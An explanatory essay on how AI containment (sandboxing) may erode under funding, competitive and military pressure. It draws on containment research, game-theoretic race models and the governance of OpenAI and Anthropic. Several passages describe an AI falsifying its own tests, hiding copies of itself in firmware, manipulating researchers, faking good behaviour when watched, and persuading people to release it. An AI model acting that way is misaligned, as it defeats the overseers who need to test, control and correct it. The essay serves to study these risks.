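# Why sandboxed AI development may erode under military and economic pressure

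## What sandboxed AI development is, and the argument that it will not last

Sandboxed AI development means building and testing a powerful AI system inside a confined computing environment, called a sandbox, and keeping it there until its makers have reason to trust it. The sandbox limits what the system can learn about the outside world and what it can do to it. Security engineers have used sandboxes for decades. If they suspect that an email attachment carries a virus, they can open it on a simulated computer with no network connection and no real files, watch what happens, and then delete the simulated computer. The theory goes back at least to 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles.

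An untrusted AI program may be cleverer than any virus, and eventually cleverer than the people watching it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), lists what such a system might try, including falsifying its own tests, hiding dormant copies of itself in device firmware, manipulating the researchers, and breaking into other computers over the internet. They call the barriers against these actions containment. It makes sense to count human rules as containment too, such as who may talk to the system and who must sign before anyone connects it to a network, because a technical barrier lasts only as long as the people in charge keep it in place.

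Babcock and colleagues doubted the existing tools. In every major sandboxing product they looked at, someone had found a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They also worried that if a container was too awkward to use, a researcher "would break something security-critical to work around a limitation", a small example of how containment can erode even without commercial pressure. They saw containment as a temporary tool for testing systems whose safety would eventually rest on something sturdier, such as the system having learned what humans value. Most people who propose a sandbox expect to open it one day, and the dispute is over when to open it and who decides.

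### Virtual worlds and simboxes

The philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential version of the idea in *The Singularity* (2010), which asked how people might get safely through an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smarter than humans design still smarter machines. One precaution he recommended was to create such systems in virtual worlds simulated inside a computer. An AI could act freely there while its makers studied it under many conditions, and only then would they decide whether to give it access to the real world. The ideal case, which he called the "leakproof singularity", was a simulated world whose laws permit no action that leads out of it.

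He then argued against this ideal. A world from which nothing leaks is pointless, because people must observe it to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe affects them. The makers will also presumably keep a way to let the system out, since many of its benefits depend on access to the real world. A system that can talk to them can describe those benefits, such as curing diseases, ending poverty and saving lives in the coming days. Even without talking, a superintelligence with enough human text to read could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would get its observers to release it.

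Chalmers wanted barriers against information flowing in as well as out, with no conversation, no data about humans, and as few traces of design in the simulated world as possible. Even then, he concluded, a superintelligence that wants to leave almost certainly will. He reserved the proposal for earlier systems, at human level or somewhat above, where he thought it reasonable to hope for an initial period of safe observation. If those systems looked benign and helpful, their makers could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the systems to physical bodies and giving them access to their own code.

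*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) turned this into something closer to an engineering plan. It proposes a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, which is a simulated world for testing whether a given design of AI mind is both capable and altruistic. A small society of AI agents grows up in it, learns, cooperates and competes. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, a richer one would resemble the game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be whole fantasy worlds in which magic stands in for technology. Panels of human judges score how the agents treat one another. In the hardest test, one agent wins enough power to rule its world and must choose between keeping that power and giving up its own life to resurrect the others.

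Cannell would raise agents in worlds so primitive that the agents have no concept of a computer or a simulation and never learn that they are being watched. Their ignorance makes escape unlikely. It also makes the test more reliable, because an agent that suspects it is being judged has a reason to fake good behaviour. Developers of present-day frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, instead train them on text from the internet, which Cannell wanted to withhold from an untested system.

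Cannell estimates that sandboxing adds little cost, because a developer that needs N training runs anyway would ideally pay for N+1, with the last run outside the sandbox. That estimate covers computing but not delay. The sandbox also tests only a design, and the final run produces a new system with access to real-world knowledge. A design that behaved well in a simulated fantasy world may behave differently there. Cannell's scheme also allows information to leave the simulation, in amounts that depend on the ratio of reward to risk. For most agents, only a score or nothing at all may leave, but everything may leave for an agent whose strategic value is high enough. Someone has to estimate that reward, and the people funding the work will have a stake in the estimate.

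### Five levels of access

Between a sealed simulation and a product on sale lie several intermediate arrangements. A working scale of five levels, which is a convenience and no industry standard, keeps them apart:

1. Sealed simulation. People observe the system, and it knows nothing of them. Cannell's simbox is the model case.
2. Vetted answers only. People put questions to the system, and someone checks each reply before anybody acts on it. A chemist might ask for a candidate drug and get back a structure for colleagues to examine, while the system itself never touches a laboratory.
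3. Internal use with tools. The developer puts its own unreleased model to work, for instance writing and running code on the company's machines.
4. Access for selected outsiders. A few customers, safety testers or a defence ministry use the system under contract.
5. General release. Anyone can subscribe to the system or download it.

The levels rank systems by breadth of contact, which corresponds only roughly to danger. A model with free access to its developer's servers may be able to do more harm than one that gives the public recipe advice. Erosion means moving a system up this scale, or weakening the rules that govern such moves, before the system has met the safety condition its developer set.

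A system can move up the scale by escape or by release. It escapes when it gets past its containment against its makers' wishes, for example by exploiting a software flaw or deceiving a guard. It is released when people decide to give it wider access. The distinction is less clear when the system persuades people. If it talks an operator into breaking the rules, it has escaped. If a board votes to open the sandbox after hearing what the system could earn, that is a release, even if the system prepared the presentation. Escape is no longer hypothetical after the sandbox failures of 2026. But stronger containment does little to prevent release, because the people who decide to release the system also control its containment.

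Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, drew this distinction and gave four reasons why people might deliberately release a confined AI. He focused most on economic benefit and competitive pressure. Firms automate whatever they can, an AI needs enough freedom of action to run a business, and a company whose rivals hand over more control risks losing to them. Sotala thought established firms may hold back because a malfunction could cost them dearly, but that this caution gives startups an opening to take the risk. He doubted that fear of losses would restrain firms everywhere, pointing to algorithmic trading, where firms entrust enormous sums to software even though a glitch cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012.

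He found the same drift in military practice. The US military aimed to move operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each possibly lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Some missile-defence systems already left their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Sotala gives three other reasons people might release an AI. They might think it wrong to confine it, perhaps because they have come to see it as something like their child. They might believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is safe. Or they might be desperate. Someone facing death from illness or defeat in war could rationally prefer a small chance of rescue by a dangerous AI to near-certain death. The ethical reason has little to do with funders, meaning the investors, corporate partners and states that pay for development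 and expect something back. But funding may strongly affect whether people believe an AI is safe, because those who judge its safety often work for an organisation that gains if they approve it.

Sotala also described a case in which the AI stays contained but ends up in control anyway. After a run of good advice, people begin to follow its recommendations automatically, and challenging them gets harder. Officials who follow the advice exactly also avoid blame when things go wrong. Sotala's example is a robot that locates snipers and points them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have come to trust it are in a sense already carrying out its orders, and arming the robot would only remove the need for a human to pull the trigger. A system can therefore remain officially limited to giving answers for people to vet long after the vetting has become a formality, without anyone having decided to release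 it.

### Who first said that the funders would open the box

The general idea about rivalry is older than Chalmers's paper. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He wrote that the advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that laws or customs against it would only let someone else get there first. *Deep Dive*, a later commentary, quotes this passage with approval. The passage is about bans, however, and does not mention sandboxes.

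The earliest clear argument that money could weaken a sandbox seems to be a message Carl Feynman posted to the SL4 mailing list in June 2001. He imagined a superintelligence in a box that people visit one at a time. One visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, another with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved math problem), and a third, a pharmacologist, with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The machine never asks to leave. Then the billionaire offers five billion dollars to let it run a mutual fund, and the pharmacologist wants to give it a chemistry lab. The keeper can refuse, but Feynman asked whether the board of directors or the government would.

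It is a thought experiment about a machine of near-magical ability, so it proves nothing about how real boards behave. It usefully leaves out manipulation, so all the pressure comes from people who have already profited and want more. The scenario lacks only a competitor.

Chalmers made this argument in two brief remarks. He wrote that to the extent that competitive forces, "whether financial, intellectual, or military", drive the path to AI, they may tend toward ignoring the constraints he was about to discuss. He meant constraints on AI design in general, including confinement to a virtual world, and he largely set the practical problem aside.

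The other remark describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, about whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI at or above human level. The consensus was that they would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first, and the US government would see a Chinese system as far more dangerous than an American one. Cadets do not make policy, and they were discussing a ban on building such systems, not the early opening of a sandbox. Still, a government that refuses to give up such a system because it fears a rival has much the same reason to let it out of a simulation.

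Chalmers returned to confinement in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper. One commentator, Roman Yampolskiy, held that nobody should ever release a confined AI, even if there is reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed, because someone will probably produce an unconfined system smarter than humans sooner or later, and it had better be benign. Another commentator, Ben Goertzel, wanted to build an "AI Nanny" to stop others from building smarter-than-human AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that an AI Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so an ordinary system will probably have overtaken it by the time it exists. The same reasoning applies to any developer that takes extra time over safety. But his remarks on confinement don't address who pays for it, and Feynman's question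 about the board remains the more direct statement of the argument.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system is useful only through its contact with the world.
2. Funders gain from more contact, and they gain more if it comes sooner.
3. Funders can overrule or replace the people who guard the sandbox.
4. Rivals punish delay.

Therefore containment tends to weaken before anyone has shown the system to be safe.

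Premise 1 is almost a truism if "contact" includes merely looking, which is all that Chalmers's point about observation requires. But the argument works only if usefulness keeps growing as access widens. That is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is what customers will pay for. If a developer could fund its work by selling only vetted answers, much of the pressure would stop at the second level.

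The second premise depends on how long funders will wait and who bears the losses from an accident. An investor who expects to pay for an accident has a reason to be patient that an investor with limited liability does not. The terms of investments and government contracts are directly relevant to both questions, and formal models of races between developers identify conditions under which releasing early is a better strategy than waiting.

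Premise 3 had the least support in this early literature. Feynman posed it as a question, and Sotala's scenarios mostly treat the developer as a single actor that makes its own decisions. The premise is also among the easier ones to check, since company charters and statutes specify who appoints the board, who can dismiss the head of safety, and whether a state can compel access. How people have used those powers in actual disputes is better evidence than the documents themselves.

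Premise 4 can be tested by checking whether developers that waited lost customers, staff and money to those that did not, or whether their rivals waited too, as has sometimes happened with other hazardous technologies. Without this premise, the argument is weaker but still holds, because a developer under no competitive threat could still give in to an impatient funder.

The conclusion describes a tendency, so one developer that keeps its system sandboxed would not refute it. Testing it requires a safety condition that the developer wrote down in advance, the date the system met that condition, and the date access widened. Without that record, an observer can't tell whether a company opened the sandbox because the tests went well or because it was running out of money.

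## When early release pays better than waiting

A developer can have good financial reasons to open a sandbox early even if it has estimated the danger correctly. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how.

A developer can release its system now or keep it in the sandbox for another year of testing. A successful release earns a prize of 100. If there is an accident, the developer earns nothing and pays 200, the legal cap on its liability, while society as a whole loses 5,000. The chance of an accident is 5% now and would be 1% after the year of testing. The discount rate is 15%, so the developer's funders value 115 next year the same as 100 today. A rival also has a 20% chance of taking the whole prize during the year.

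Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 to the developer. Without a rival, waiting would be worth (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200) / 1.15, or about 84, so the developer would be nearly indifferent. With a rival, the developer has only an 80% chance of getting that value, which reduces the value of waiting to about 67, so it releases now.

Society does better if the developer waits. If we count the prize as a gain no matter who wins it and ignore discounting, releasing now is worth 95 − 250 = −155 to society. Waiting is worth 99 − 50 = 49 if there is no rival. If there is a rival that would release at once with a 5% accident risk, waiting is worth 0.8 × 49 − 0.2 × 155, or about 8. In that case, waiting lowers the developer's expected payoff by about 18 but raises society's by about 163.

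Changing one number at a time separates the three pressures on the developer:

| | Release now | Wait, no rival | Wait, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 85 | 84 | 67 |
| Discount rate 5% instead of 15% | 85 | 92 | 74 |
| Rival's chance 5% instead of 20% | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| Developer pays 1,000 instead of 200 | 45 | 77 | 62 |

Impatience matters least here. Without a rival, the developer waits at any discount rate below about 14%, so impatience changes the decision only when it is already close. Rivalry has a stronger effect. Even with a discount rate of zero, the developer gets only 78 from waiting when the rival has a 20% chance, and it would prefer to wait only if that chance fell below about 12%.

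Liability has the largest effect, and the developer will wait even if it bears far less than the full 5,000. Without a rival, it waits once an accident would cost it about 216, and with the rival, once it would cost about 607. But the developer must be able to pay. A startup with 200 in the bank can lose only 200, however much it legally owes. A real developer's impatience and exposure depend on its funding terms.

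Developers who release early sometimes argue that a more careless rival would otherwise release first. In the example, this argument can hold, but only if the rival is both careless and a close competitor. If the rival's system had a 10% accident risk, its release would be worth −410 to society. Even then, waiting would be better for society unless the rival had more than a 44% chance of winning.

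*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that caution need not return even if an accident would be large enough to harm the developer, whoever caused it. In its model the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy. The invented example shows how much this depends on what the developer expects of its rival. If the rival is certain to release at once with a 5% risk, the developer faces a 5% chance of catastrophe whatever it does and may as well try for the prize. But if the rival has only a 20% chance of releasing first, waiting cuts the danger from 5% to 1.8%, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. A developer that overestimates its rival may therefore release early when the actual risks would favor waiting.

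### A model of the race

The example treats the rival as a fixed probability, but real rivals respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this interaction, and later authors have extended and disputed the model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, a team gains one point by going from complete safety to no precautions, while capabilities can differ by up to ten.

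A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team's system works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For each of three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

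Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

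If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If every team has full information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can keep without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. When Δ is very small, the leader must therefore drop almost every precaution to stay ahead.

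Putting numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. It is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters, as the last row of the table shows.

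These percentages are not forecasts. Much of the risk comes from the assumption that, at full enmity, a team about to lose has nothing more to lose from a disaster. The model also leaves out time and funders. But that makes it useful for the question of sandboxes, because it removes two of the pressures in the invented example, impatience and a liability cap that limits what a team loses in a disaster. Even without them, rivalry is enough to make the model's teams give up precautions.

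*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) later supported the finding about the number of competitors. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

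### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

The claim that ignorance is safer has not held up as well. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins about 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and about 99% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

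When states learn each other's capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plotted, public information was safer when *m* was below about 6. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that complete ignorance is never worse than each side knowing only its own strength. But developers can hardly avoid learning something about their own systems, so the practical choice is between secrecy and openness.

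They illustrate the cost of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4, while it had 40. The example shows haste based on a false estimate, but not that the haste made accidents more likely, which is what the model is about.

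Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Safety falls further in these races because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. This model fits AI companies better than a race with a single winner, since the company that comes second usually releases its system as well.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contradicts the case for secrecy more directly. In its model, two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's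 at a lower rate β.

Whether firms race depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms starting level with the safety line will not hold themselves to it indefinitely. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms can sustain a safe pace out of self-interest. Between the two limits either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects of the other. In one of their examples from this middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it also races and 0.3396 if it slows down. It therefore races, although two evenly matched firms would both earn more if both slowed down.

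Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can now race unseen during that delay and build a lead it can keep before anyone notices. When the danger is moderate and the delay is long enough, the understanding collapses. They conclude that firms could gain by committing to disclose their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

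The two sides disagree because information has different effects in their models. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level once, and knowing the rival's strength only tells it how much safety it must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so each can respond to a rival's speeding up by speeding up too. The prospect of that response restrains both firms, but only if they can see each other's progress. Companies that release a new model every few months are in the same position as Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so the argument for openness looks stronger for them. The older warning against openness would still apply to a secret race towards one decisive breakthrough.

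Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience makes a safe pace easier to sustain, as in the invented example. Less reassuringly, they find that low risk favours racing. Their firms count only their own lost profits, so an accident that would be ruinous for the public but merely expensive for the firms counts as low risk. The capped liability of 200 in the example has the same effect.

### The argument that the race defeats itself

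All these models assume that winning is worth something. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges that assumption for the highest-stakes case, a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. People who favour such a race usually make both assumptions, but the paper argues that if both are true, racing is a terrible idea.

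A rival that understands what superintelligence would mean will see the project as a threat to its existence, partly because superintelligence might disable its nuclear deterrent. It therefore has reason to sabotage or attack the data centres before the work is finished. The racing state avoids this danger if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there was no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard with a project this large. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win the race, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

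The race also makes it harder to keep control of the system. Gradual improvement would let rivals catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. Methods of control that worked before the jump may fail after it, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Whoever controls a machine that can defeat foreign armies can probably also overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so a democracy that wins the race might not remain a democracy.

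Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, both states get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. On these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite imperfect monitoring could therefore give it enough confidence to hold back.

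*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the same contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It assumes that states value relative capability over absolute safety because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. The dispute is over what a state gets by racing alone. Raising that payoff from 2 to 12 in Katzke and Futerman's illustration turns their trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees with Katzke and Futerman, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

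 This argument holds up on its own terms, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to.

The argument for holding back fails first for anyone who thinks losing control of a superintelligence is unlikely. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Trusting China more could change that decision, but only if it lowered the 20% estimate below 10%. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 1% would need to be 99% sure of its rival's restraint, and hardly any treaty offers that.

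*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. When several developers judge the same kind of system, the one with the lowest risk estimate tends to release first, and that estimate is often too low.

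Liability does not solve this problem. Even with no rival and liability for the full 5,000, the developer in the invented example would still release now if it believed the present risk was about 1.1%, because a year of testing would then seem to bring almost no benefit. If the true risk were 5%, releasing now would be an honest but very expensive mistake.

The argument also barely covers gains short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that gradual improvements would not give anyone a decisive advantage, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. No state is likely to bomb a data centre because a company released a better coding assistant. The company still earns the revenue, and an army still benefits from better logistics software.

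In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) tries to extend the case against racing to these ordinary gains. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safety for a lead that disappears so quickly. The argument works well for a government thinking about national security over decades, but less well for a company, which may need only a few months' lead to sign up customers. And in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals cut safety most when they know they are close.

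The pressure to release early is hardest to counter for systems that are useful, somewhat risky and well short of superintelligence. Each release can look like a reasonable bet to the people making it, but a developer that releases ten successive models, each with a 5% risk of an accident, has about a 40% chance of at least one.

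## How investors press for early release

Training and running a frontier model requires data centres that take years to build, and suppliers want a customer to commit to paying before they start. A developer therefore commits to payments long before it knows how capable or safe its next model will be. Its own customers mostly pay by use, so its income each month depends on offering a model they want at the time. If income falls short, the developer has to raise more money, and new investors look for revenue or a visible lead over rivals. The computing contract thus puts pressure on the developer to release a finished model quickly, because the model earns nothing in a sandbox while the payments continue.

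Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, a full year's revenue would not quite cover the coming year's payments. Other totals for these commitments are lower because they leave out contracts that Anthropic can still cancel. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* notes that many of the payments are due however little computing the company uses. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default,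 according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter. If the company had delayed those models by six months, it would have lost only part of that revenue, because some customers would have moved to a rival but many would have kept paying for the older model. Older models also lose value fast. By one measure in the same article, the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024.

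Anthropic nevertheless has plenty of cash. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September, and the listing brought in roughly $79 billion more. Together those sums would cover three years of payments at next year's rate, even with no revenue. The payments will probably rise, but the company can still afford to keep a model sandboxed for several extra months. The pressure on it comes mainly from investors, who paid a share price that assumes future growth.

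OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has looked more financially stretched. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company expected to burn $115 billion (cash spent minus cash taken in) through 2029. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had burned about $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, and had told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier spoken of $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two computing figures cover different periods, but the lower one suggests that OpenAI can scale back some of its plans when money is tight.

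### How OpenAI's investors gained ground

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In *OpenAI LP* (2019), its leaders announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, saying they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would keep the rest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules kept investors away from decisions about release. But the cap did not make them more patient, because even a capped return is worth more the sooner it arrives.

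Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later. It had no vote on the board but gained a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. Such rights matter for containment because they let a second company widen access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed the tests. The licence did exclude artificial general intelligence, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it.

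In November 2023 the board used its formal power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later OpenAI announced that he would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Investors had no vote on these decisions, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a pending sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Staff equity gives employees a reason to protect the share price, which this dispute put at risk, and the board could not win without their support.

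It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because employees were also personally loyal to Altman and had little explanation from the board. The episode was also not a fight over opening a sandbox. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded that it arose from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The episode does show that a board with full legal authority could not uphold its decision once the staff and the main partner opposed it.

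Investors then wrote their demands into the funding terms. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, Reuters reported that investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the valuation if the company did not restructure within two years. In the spring of 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion and announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Under this kind of term, called a conversion condition, the investor pays in full only if the company changes its legal form. SoftBank's condition concerned ownership and set no date for releasing any model, but it made half of the investment depend on replacing the rules of 2019.

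OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The recapitalisation of October 2025 turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft held about 27% of it and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26%. Ordinary shares replaced the shares with capped returns. Microsoft's licence now ran to 2032 and covered models built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. An independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached it.

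The attorneys general won concessions in return. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release even when OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it. On paper, OpenAI's investors have less say over a release than shareholders in most companies. But the Foundation's wealth now consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it gains financially when the share price rises, even though its role is to guard the mission.

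### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders tried to avoid that conflict. The company is also a public benefit corporation, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust's special share pays nothing. Another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the other three directors. Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, mostly hold shares without votes.

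Critics doubt that the trust would stop a release. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one critic called Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and argued that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than formal safety rules do. The charge about investors had some basis in the trust's original design. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The share structure of 2026 shifted that power toward insiders. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

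Anthropic therefore relies mainly on its founders to resist impatient investors, and the trust is a weaker check on the founders if they become impatient themselves. Being a public benefit corporation adds little protection against either group. Delaware law allows directors of such a company to put safety ahead of profit, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to balance the two, not members of the public whom an early release would endanger.

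### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's listing gives outside shareholders very few votes that count, unlike most listings. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that they will have no voice in how the company is run. But they can still sell their shares, which can push down the price. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces what staff earn, which matters because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. During those months, a long delay to a model could cost employees a good deal of money, though so could an accident.

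A company going public must also tell investors about risks to the business, and Anthropic listed its own caution among them. In a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, it warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. It disclosed that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to improve security, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports its warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that any investor objected to the pause. If anything, the warning makes further pauses easier to defend, because shareholders bought in knowing that pauses might happen.

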